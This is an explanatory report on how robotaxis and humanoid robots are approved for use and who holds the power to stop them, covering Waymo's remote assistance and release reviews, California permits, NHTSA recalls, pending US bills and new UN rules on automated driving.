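# Who approves robots and self-driving vehicles for use, and who may stop them

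## What is approved, what a stop is, and who can order either

Robots and self-driving vehicles sense their surroundings, compute what to do and then move, with nobody steering them from moment to moment. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the term "physical AI" for such systems, which perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, and companies are preparing humanoid robots for factory work. These machines can injure people, so someone has to decide whether they may be used, and someone has to be able to stop them if that decision turns out badly.

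In this report, sign-off means the decision by a named person or body that a system may go into use under stated conditions. Stop authority means the recognised power to halt or restrict a machine, a fleet or a service. Sign-off and stop authority often belong to different people, and countries and American states assign them differently.

### One robotaxi, taken apart

In 2026 the American company Waymo began offering rides in a robotaxi called the Ojai. According to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, the base vehicle comes from Zeekr, an electric-car brand owned by the Chinese group Geely. Waymo supplies the sensors, computers and software, a package it calls the Driver and also adapts to a Hyundai model (Waymo, 2026). Regulators call such a package an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that together perform the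 whole driving task without a human driver. The current generation has 13 cameras, four lidars (which measure distance with laser light), six radars and microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2024). Waymo designs some of the chips itself, while the radar uses chipsets that have become cheaper across the industry.

The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, describes the software's several jobs in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). Perception turns raw sensor data into lane edges, objects and the vehicle's own position, often using satellite signals and a detailed map. Prediction estimates where nearby pedestrians and cars will go. Planning selects a lane, a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. An early error affects every later step. If perception misses a cyclist, prediction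 won't forecast the cyclist's path, and the planner may send the car through the space the cyclist occupies. One company can write all of this software or buy parts of it. The map may also come from an outside supplier, and it becomes outdated whenever a city moves a kerb or closes a street.

A robotaxi also depends on a mobile network and on people in an office. When Waymo's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who advises the vehicle or gives it new goals but does not drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The median one-way delay on the link was 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, where outside vendors help to supervise them.

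Other companies give their remote staff different powers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff may only give advice, and that it requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody answers its request (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

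Waymo's software has followed incorrect advice from a remote assistant at least once, although the company says it can reject bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, into a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant had supplied incorrect information. One case doesn't establish a rate, and nobody outside the companies can compute one, because none of the seven that Markey questioned would disclose how often remote staff intervene. But the case does show that an approval can miss a failure if it checks the vehicle and the assistant separately. An inspector could have passed the brakes and the cameras and found the assistant properly trained, and the car would still have gone past the bus. In *Waymo Tap-Dances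 about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman also concludes that the robotaxi and the remote assistant should be judged in combination (Koopman, 2026).

Another reason to approve the whole system is that its parts change over time. ITF points out that a certificate for automatic braking loses its basis once the hazard-detection software that triggers the brakes has changed. Its report also describes AI code that may rewrite itself after certification. That probably overstates the matter for robotaxis today, since Waymo describes separate software releases, each of which it validates. But even without self-rewriting code, a new release or a new lidar is enough to produce a combination that nobody tested the first time.

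Approval has to cover the whole integrated physical AI system, meaning the vehicle or robot together with its AI components, other software, networks and people. It also has to specify where it applies. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work, and a car that is safe in dry Phoenix may be unsafe in a Denver snowstorm. Because a system has so many suppliers, the law also has to make someone responsible for the result. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), counts as a "manufacturer" anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing autonomous technology. Under that definition, Waymo is responsible for the Ojai's driving, whoever built the car.

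### Forms of approval

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An approver reads it, but it has no legal force of its own. California expects it to cover faults in hardware and software, harm that can occur when every part works as intended, AI safety, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the law, and no government body approves it beforehand. American federal law uses self-certification for new vehicles. Under type approval, which European countries use, a public authority approves a vehicle design before anyone may sell or use vehicles of that type.

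A deployment permit is a licence to operate a system for the public, and the authority that issues it can later restrict, suspend or revoke it. A recall is a formal duty to remedy a safety defect in all affected products after their release, often through a software update.

These forms can apply to the same car. Before a robotaxi may carry the public in California, its maker must certify that the vehicle meets federal standards, or show an exemption, and describe its safety case to the DMV. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker must also certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the vehicles are safe for the state's roads. The state's permit therefore relies partly on self-certification. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, a second state body, the Public Utilities Commission, has separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

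### Levels of stopping

"Stopping" a robotaxi can mean anything from one car pulling over to a company losing its licence. The levels below start with a single machine and get broader.

**The machine stops itself.** When a vehicle cannot continue its trip safely, its ADS should bring it to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Braking can begin at once, but finding a good place to stop may take longer. Waymo's cars should pull over after a collision or when they cannot keep a stable connection to remote staff. The rest of the fleet keeps operating. Software can respond only to trouble it detects, and in the car that passed the school bus, it detected no reason to stop. A stopped car may also need rescuing. Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote in its letter to Markey that it may send field staff when it cannot resolve a problem remotely.

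**A person nearby stops it.** In a factory, this can be as quick as pressing an emergency-stop button. It is harder on the road, where a firefighter may face an empty car with no driver to speak to. Since July 2026, California has required makers of lighter driverless vehicles to provide a two-way voice device through which emergency officials can reach remote staff within 30 seconds. California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also lists access to manual override systems among the requirements. However, the regulation requires only that police and firefighters be able to use an override system to immobilise or move the car if it has one. Either way, the stop affects only the vehicle in front of them.

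**Remote staff stop a vehicle.** Motional's staff may direct a vehicle to stop safely in unusual situations such as an emergency scene, and California now requires that remote staff be able to immobilise a car. The signal takes a fraction of a second, but noticing the problem takes longer. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and could hardly do so with 70 people for 3,000 vehicles (about one for every 43). A remote stop therefore usually waits for a request from the vehicle or a call from someone at the scene, and it leaves the other vehicles running.

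**The company pauses a fleet.** A company can decide on its own to stop sending out cars, without a hearing or legal finding. California's rule on emergency areas suggests how quickly regulators think a company can act. When an emergency official sends a message closing off an area, the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid it, though clearing the streets may take longer. Service continues elsewhere, and even a complete pause by one company leaves its competitors' cars on the road. Privately owned vehicles are harder to stop because the company does not dispatch them. It has to be able to switch off their self-driving function instead.

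**An authority can restrict, suspend or revoke permission.** An operational restriction limits a fleet's size, area, road types, hours or conditions without ending the permit, so cars may still run by day, for example, or with a test driver aboard. A suspension halts the permission until the company has dealt with the problem, and a revocation withdraws it. In California, the DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice of a suspension or revocation, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which is roughly a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. A revocation in California does not apply to the same company's vehicles in Arizona.

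**A recall** begins when the maker reports a defect to the national regulator, which in the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The maker must then remedy the defect in every affected vehicle. If the remedy is a software update, it can take only as long as engineers need to write, test and send it out. A recall is the widest of these measures because it applies across state lines, but cars with the defect can keep driving until the fix arrives, unless the company pauses them or an authority steps in. In California, the DMV can immediately suspend permission for vehicles under an open recall that concerns the driving system.

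The table shows who holds each power. The entries vary by country, and one company often fills several roles. Waymo, for example, is both maker and operator, and it employs or contracts the remote workers.

| Actor | Can it approve? | Can it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Signs off its own product; under self-certification no government approval comes first | Yes, one vehicle or the whole fleet, if it keeps remote access |
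| Component supplier | Its own part only | Not directly; it can warn the maker or withhold updates |
| Operator | Decides whether to put an approved system into service | Yes, its own fleet |
| Assessor | Gives an opinion, or a certificate where the law calls for one | Rarely; it can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| National regulator | Yes under type approval, no under self-certification | Yes, through recalls or withdrawal of approval |
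| State or city | A state can issue permits; Californian cities receive notice of a deployment | A state can restrict, suspend or revoke; a city mostly acts through its emergency officials |
| Emergency services | No | One vehicle at the scene; in California, also an order to clear an area |
| Worker | No | A machine within reach, or one under remote supervision, if the employer grants the authority |
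| Passenger | No, beyond declining to ride | Can ask remote staff for help |

The people in the last three rows are closest to the danger but have no part in approval. Their power to stop a robot or vehicle depends largely on equipment and permissions that the company provides.

### The same questions in a factory

Suppose a manufacturer brings in a humanoid robot to carry parts between workstations. One firm may have built the body, another may have trained the AI model that controls it, and a third may connect the robot to the plant's network. The employer decides when it starts work, usually without a public permit for that particular site. The robot's operating domain is a specific area of the factory floor, with certain loads and certain people nearby. *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, Ono's opinion article for the World Economic Forum, gives the example of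 a robot that drops a part during a handover or loses its balance on a floor laid out for humans. Ono, who runs a company in Japan, also notes that changing the model can alter the robot's motion paths and safety margins. The ITF makes the same point about braking.

Ono wants executives to choose which decisions no algorithm may make, engineers to define stop rules and safe states, and workers to have clear authority to override the machine without penalty. The article gives no examples of this arrangement working or failing. Ono does recognise that a stop button alone is not enough, because a worker who expects a reprimand for halting the line may hesitate to press it. The safe state also takes some engineering, since a taxi can stand still at the kerb but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone.

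### Five views on where authority should lie

People who agree on all these facts still disagree about who should hold the powers. Their positions fall into roughly five groups, and most legal systems mix them.

- The maker should sign off, because it knows the system best, and government should act when defects appear. American federal vehicle law comes closest to this.
- Government should approve the vehicle type before anyone uses it, as in European type approval.
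- An independent assessor should judge the robot and the evidence for its safety. EU law does this for certain products through notified bodies, organisations designated to check whether those products meet the rules.
- Permission should come in stages and stay revocable, as it does in California.
- People near the machine should be able to stop it, whoever approved it. Workplace rules on emergency stops reflect this view, and so do California's new powers for emergency officials.

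Views on who should approve and stop these machines differ over four questions. The first is how much testing can show about safety before deployment. If tests reveal little about rare events, approval in advance is less useful and permission in stages looks better. The second is whether a system made of approved parts can itself count as approved, and how much of an approval a software update reopens. Updates are awkward for any approval system built around a fixed vehicle type. The third is who has stopped fleets so far, and whether they did it in time. If companies have reliably paused their own fleets, the case for leaving sign-off with the maker is stronger than if regulators had to force them. The fourth is when stopping does harm. A stalled robotaxi can block an ambulance, and each additional person with the power to stop a machine might stop it in the wrong place.

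## The view that the maker should sign off and government should act on defects

Under American federal law, manufacturers certify their own new vehicles, and NHTSA acts later if it finds a defect. Defenders of this arrangement think it suits self-driving vehicles even better than ordinary cars.

Supporters of this view start from what the maker knows. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, judges a new release from simulations, closed-course tests, public-road driving and the record of earlier releases. They say a "fully quantitative aggregate roll-up of risks" is not currently achievable. If they are right, a regulator can't just set a test with a pass mark. Someone has to weigh very different kinds of evidence, and the engineers who produced it know best where it is weak. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026),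 an interview study across several companies, found that release decisions rest on a mix of requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. But this also makes a company's judgement hard to check. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

The next argument is that government approval would be too slow. In September 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, asked NHTSA to exempt its vehicles from parts of eight federal standards because the vehicles have no manual controls. The agency had still not decided by mid-2026, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. A developer can put out several software releases in that time, and an agency that had to approve each one would delay safety fixes along with new features. The comparison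 is a little unfair to regulators, since Zoox wanted an exemption rather than a routine approval.

Finally, defenders expect lawsuits and recalls to keep the maker careful. This should work better for robotaxis, which have no driver to share the blame, than for cars with driver assistance. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who had relied too heavily on such assistance. But the threat of liability has less effect on a start-up that is running out of cash, because it has less to lose than a company with money and a future to protect.

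Politicians also argue for this view on national grounds. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the Department of Transportation has described NHTSA's recent work on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate". Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, wants national safety standards that would override state restrictions, according to Fox News.

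### From certification to recall

The maker's first duty is to certify that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley explains, so they mostly set measurable tests for equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. None covers automated driving.

NHTSA's June 2026 proposal to change the brake standard shows how large that gap is. It would drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles that no human will ever drive, though these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. The standard does not address whether the brakes come on at the right moment in a given traffic situation, which NHTSA calls "an independent question". A company that certifies a robotaxi therefore vouches that its brakes can stop the car within the required distance once applied, but it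 does not certify to any federal standard that the software will apply them for a cyclist. The United States does not yet have even self-certification for the driving itself, because no federal standard covers it.

A vehicle that cannot meet the standards needs an exemption. Zoox first obtained one under a programme that does not let companies charge for rides. To run a paid service, it applied under a different rule, Part 555, which generally requires NHTSA to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one. These exemptions are temporary and limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. They are the closest thing to prior approval in the federal system, but the need for one depends on missing equipment, so a robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can usually avoid the process regardless of how well its software drives.

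Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires dozens of companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems, the more serious ones within five days of learning about them. The reports can lead to a defect investigation, as they did for Avride, a company testing in Texas. After reviewing Avride's reports and footage of several incidents, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, on May 6, 2026. According to Covington, it concerns how the vehicles change lanes, respond to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and respond to stationary objects that partly block the lane. NHTSA began examining these basic driving skills only after the crashes.

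A maker must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of identifying it. Makers start most recalls themselves, sometimes under pressure from the agency. In 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after one of them entered a flooded Texas road, an incident mentioned in ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That must have been close to its whole fleet, which numbered 3,000 in February. Cars that run the same software share its defects, though one update may also fix them all.

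NHTSA's immediate powers are mostly limited to gathering information. It can demand documents, data and sworn answers, and fine a company that withholds them. Forcing a recall on an unwilling maker takes much longer, because NHTSA must first issue an initial decision that a defect exists and let the company and the public respond. It can then make a final decision and order the recall, which the company can contest in federal court. For a quicker stop, the Justice Department would have to ask a judge for an injunction. NHTSA has no power like the California DMV's to suspend a permit immediately, which the DMV used against General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. The federal truck regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), can order an imminently dangerous truck or operator off the road, but it does not oversee ordinary robotaxis.

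In the days after a serious failure, federal law largely leaves it to the company to decide whether to stop operating. The present administration seems to accept the rules have a gap. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A few weeks earlier, NHTSA had withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme the previous administration had proposed. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety advocates had objected that a voluntary scheme would not be comprehensive enough.

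### How Waymo approves a release

The government does not examine driving software before release, so the company's internal review serves as the approval. Waymo has published more about its review than most companies have about theirs. It reviews each release as a combination of particular software and hardware, in one vehicle model, for one kind of service. Favarò and colleagues set out twelve criteria for this review.

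| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, with priority for those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable test |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance when other road users create a conflict, against a reference driver |
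| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in actual or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
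| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Known risks that remain after engineers have tried to reduce them |
| Field safety | Problems in service, and whether they call for a partial or complete suspension |

Some of these criteria measure driving, while others check whether staff completed the required work. For collision avoidance, one of Waymo's benchmarks is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, a stricter standard than the average driver. The predicted collision rate combines real crashes and near misses with simulated ones. For example, if a test driver took over to avoid a crash, engineers can simulate what the software would have done.

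The review also extends beyond the car. The system safety analysis covers hazards in day-to-day operation, including those in remote assistance, and a parallel review covers whether the operation can support the new release. The school-bus case shows why this scope is right, but also that such a review can still let a failure through.

Each method for evaluating a release has an owner, a technical specialist who recommends targets beforehand and then writes and presents a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders considers all the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and gives final approval for the release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the board as executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

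Waymo fixes or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that has just missed them. The board uses judgment in weighing the twelve results. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome. Still, single events have blocked a whole deployment or led Waymo to restrict an active one, according to Favarò and colleagues, who do not identify the cases.

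The board decides whether to approve the release and how widely to use it. It can exclude conditions in which the evidence is weak, such as dense fog. It can send the software to part of the fleet first and watch whether the cars behave as predicted. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage and divide the miles among cities, since heavy rain may be rare in one and common in another.

A mileage cap reduces the total harm a company expects its cars to cause by limiting how far they drive. If engineers expect one serious crash in every 10 million miles (an invented figure), a cap of 5 million miles gives an expected total of 0.5 serious crashes, and a cap of 1 million gives 0.1. Limiting the miles while the company learns more is sensible when its estimate may be wrong. But a lower cap doesn't make any individual mile safer, because a pedestrian who steps in front of one of the cars depends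 on the same software under either cap.

Waymo calls a risk an escalated issue if it stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it. Each issue needs review and approval, and staff must resolve it within a set time. Waymo tracks how many issues are open and any delays in closing them, so a release can apparently go ahead while some remain open. Accepting residual risk therefore means that named groups in the company have reviewed a known problem and decided that the service may run, perhaps with limits, while someone works on it.

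The route for resolving disagreements between people is less definite. Senior leaders can question any technical expert directly, and the owner of each method presents to the groups above. The field safety process also collects concerns from employees, riders, suppliers and the public. But Favarò and colleagues describe no veto, recorded dissent or appeal outside the company for a specialist who still objects after the steering committee has recommended approval. Waymo may have such arrangements elsewhere, but an outsider can't count on them.

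### Independence inside the company

The people who wrote Waymo's safety case did not develop or run the evaluation methods, and another internal reviewer checks the work for bias. This separation should catch some mistakes, especially those that engineers overlook in their own work. It does less to reduce commercial pressure, because everyone involved works for a company that earns money by launching. Release approval also stays with the Safety Board, which includes product and engineering executives as well as safety executives.

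Outsiders could compensate for this if they could see the targets that Waymo's own specialists recommend and its executives approve. Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets and numerical benchmarks, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to combine. That is a fair point about common standards, but without the numbers, the public can read in detail how Waymo decides and still not know how demanding the targets are.

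A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, concerns a disagreement between its safety chief and its management. The company's former head of product safety sued it in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors, and that it dismissed him in September 2025, days after his most direct written warnings. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance, that his allegations are false and that it will discredit them in court.

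The complaint gives only one side's account, so it can't establish whether Figure's robots are dangerous or why the company dismissed its safety chief. Whoever is right, it points to a weakness in letting companies sign off their own products. The company also employs the people who might object, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it dismissed them for good reasons or bad ones. Outsiders also have less information about humanoid robots, because NHTSA's crash-reporting order and recall powers apply to vehicles and not to factory machines. It seems right to me that the maker knows its product best, but that doesn't ensure that the employees who have the information will prevail.

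### What Congress may change

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Latta introduced on February 5, would keep sign-off with the maker but require it to put its reasoning in writing. It would bar companies from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without a safety case, a document supporting the company's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would cover the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the hazard analyses and the company's own acceptance criteria. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system.

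The company would hand over the safety case only if NHTSA asked for it, and the agency would not have to approve or even read it before the vehicles went on sale. Requiring a safety case could still help, because investigators would have a record of what the company believed before a crash. The bill's list of required contents does not mention remote assistants, the people who advise the cars, so a company could apparently comply while saying little about them.

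The bill has not become law. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 along party lines on February 10 (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no, although she told colleagues she expected an eventual bipartisan agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The bill was not among the 16 that the full committee approved in May (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). In June the committee still had no bipartisan deal, though its leaders hoped to add the bill to a larger transport package (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

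The main part of that package, the BUILD America 250 Act, has its own rules for driverless trucks. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, through a safety case, that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Unlike Latta's bill, it deals with remote staff at length, and would require remote drivers to hold suitable licences and work in the United States. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, but it had still not passed by mid-November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported on campaigns to abandon it. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead that committee from January, has said he will not start from scratch. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January, and would then need to be reintroduced.

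The dispute over Latta's bill is largely about preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. As introduced, the bill would stop a state from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the sale of an automated vehicle or its introduction into interstate commerce if the maker has developed the required safety case. States would keep authority over traffic laws, registration, safety inspections, insurance and congestion, and injured people could still sue.

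The text does not specify whether a permit like California's would survive. Waymo keeps its robotaxis instead of selling them, but it could argue that putting them into service introduces them into commerce, and that a state partly prohibits this by withholding a permit. California could reply that its permit governs how vehicles operate on its roads. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* takes the broad view that states could not restrict vehicles whose makers have a compliant safety case. On that reading, California would lose most of its power to approve a robotaxi on safety grounds. It would probably also lose the power to suspend one, because it could no longer require the permit that it would suspend. Police could still enforce traffic law against individual cars. The wording may also change, because Representative Gus Bilirakis has offered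 a replacement for the whole text in U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026).

The clause is less ambiguous about crash reports. States could no longer require companies to report the crashes that the bill covers, and would instead get the information from a new federal database. Companies would have to report a crash within 30 days of it happening or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later. The present federal order allows five days for serious crashes. Even if California kept its power to suspend a permit immediately, it might wait a month for the company's account of the crash that justified the suspension. Companies would also have to report their mileage every quarter for five years, which would make crash rates easier to calculate.

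## The view that government should approve the vehicle type before it is used

Type approval requires a public authority to approve a vehicle's design before the vehicle is used. Under American federal law, by contrast, a regulator might not look closely at a robotaxi's driving software until after a crash. European countries have long used type approval for brakes and headlamps, and in June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules that extend it to automated driving.

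Supporters of prior approval argue that a public body should consent on behalf of people who share the road with automated vehicles. A passenger can decline to get into a robotaxi, but a cyclist in the next lane can't opt out, and no company could ask everyone on a street before each test. Governments already treat human drivers this way, since a learner has to pass a test before driving alone. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that an automated driving system takes over the driver's role, so regulators should evaluate it as a driver. In the organisation's December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. A survey isn't consent, and a national government may approve something that the people on a particular street would refuse. But voters can at least remove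 a government, while they have no such power over a company's safety board.

Supporters also think that makers have reasons to be optimistic about safety, because each month of delay costs a company money while much of the harm from a bad launch falls on other people. Even an honest engineer who has to choose between two defensible assumptions about a rare hazard may choose the one that lets the release go ahead. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". A government reviewer could also see the numerical targets that Waymo keeps from the public and judge whether they are demanding enough.

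The remaining argument is that one approval can serve many countries. A carmaker would rather go through approval once than repeat it for every government, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum, expects common rules to help companies expand across markets. This argument is more about cost than safety, and a fault that one authority misses can affect every country that relies on its approval.

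### Two UN rules with different legal effects

The forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. The two texts set similar technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

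Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement on mutual recognition, so when an authority in one country approves a vehicle type, the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. GTR 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. It is a template for domestic law, so companies cannot apply for approval under it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member country is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the template, and a country that finds it cannot do so gives its reasons in writing. The United States could therefore support GTR 26 without committing itself to approve any vehicles. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance, which would leave sign-off with the maker and might include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance.

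Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, and the treaty procedure gives them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around January 30, 2027, later than UN News expected, which was about a month after the vote. A country can also opt out while the others go ahead.

### What the authority examines

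A test track cannot reproduce every junction, cyclist and downpour that a self-driving vehicle will meet. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the new rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and reports on vehicles in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

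The approval authority, or a technical service it designates for testing and inspection, first audits the company's safety management system. This is the set of processes the company uses to find, judge and control safety risks over a product's life. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have the auditors check, for example, that the safety policy describes who is responsible for what and includes evidence of commitment to safety. The audit alone is not enough, because a company with good processes can still build a bad car.

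The maker also has to test the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Simulation lets engineers repeat situations too rare or dangerous to stage, but the results are of little use if the simulated world behaves unlike the real one, so the maker has to show that its simulation tools are credible. Guidance proposed by the engineering body SAE would require the maker to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the system during testing. If the system contributed to the collision, the maker would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause (proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

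The maker combines the results in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the vehicle yields to pedestrians at night. The argument would explain why the chosen tests are enough to support that claim, and the evidence would be the test results. The authority assesses the reasoning and can run its own confirmatory tests, using the safety case and the system's operational design domain to choose scenarios. It may test inside that domain, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the domain are useful because a car designed for dry roads still has to respond sensibly when it starts to snow.

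The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but the rules set no numerical threshold for this. Under the draft guidance, makers would explain how they apply the standard and allow for national differences. One maker could compare its system with a model of a human driver, as Waymo does, while another could assess particular behaviours. Makers could therefore pass using benchmarks of different difficulty. Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's main lobby group, both want objective criteria for the comparison, although the Alliance opposes much of what Consumer Reports asks for. The Alliance also objected to a clause in the draft GTR under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no driver, human or otherwise, can guarantee that.

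Approving a type makes sense only if the type stays the same. A UN working paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out learning on the road for regulated safety systems. Engineers may retrain the software, but the new version must be validated and assessed again before the maker sends it to cars. An approved vehicle should therefore not contain the self-rewriting code that worries the ITF. A later section takes up the harder question of how large a change must be before the authority has to review the type again.

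After approval, the maker has to monitor its vehicles, notify the authority promptly of critical events and report wider trends periodically. Each vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. The Alliance thinks the draft's reporting thresholds were too low, because an injury needing "medical attention" could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage, and a minor knock to a sensor can leave a car needing a tow. The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but regulators can ignore trivial reports, and higher thresholds might prevent them from learning of serious events they need to investigate.

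The largest gap concerns remote staff. The drafting group's 2026 work plan lists remote assistance among the topics the first version does not address. In October the United Kingdom proposed agreeing on terms for different kinds of remote support, and possibly adding requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected support doesn't arrive (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A maker can cover its remote staff in the safety case, and a careful authority would ask about them. But an authority could approve a robotaxi under Regulation 185 without any specific rule on remote assistants, even though an assistant's mistake contributed to the school-bus incident.

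### Who signs, and who can withdraw approval

The maker signs the application and vouches for the safety case. A technical service may do the audit and tests and report on them, but the approval authority makes the decision. In October the United Kingdom and its approval agency raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres. Waymo could then have its driving system, the Waymo Driver, assessed once and reuse much of the result for both the Ojai and the Hyundai. British officials listed unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties.

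The authority that grants an approval does most of the assessment for authorities in other countries. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The British delegate replied that they applied only to those granting it. A small country can therefore accept driverless cars without employing people who could assess one, but it depends on the judgement of officials abroad.

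The 1958 agreement provides some protection against a mistake. A country that finds that approved vehicles do not match the approved type, or do not meet the regulation, must tell the authority that approved them. That authority must get the problem corrected and can withdraw the approval if necessary. Other countries cannot withdraw the approval, but after considering the effect on safety, they may ban the sale and use of the vehicles on their territory until the maker corrects the fault.

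Regulators can use these powers only if they show that a vehicle fails to comply. That is easy when a headlamp is too dim, but harder when a car matches its documents and still drives badly in a situation nobody foresaw. The broad wording that the Alliance dislikes may help regulators here. If a system must avoid unreasonable risk and drive as well as a careful human, a pattern of bad driving is itself evidence that it does not comply. The maker could dispute that evidence, and a dispute over a vague standard may take a long time.

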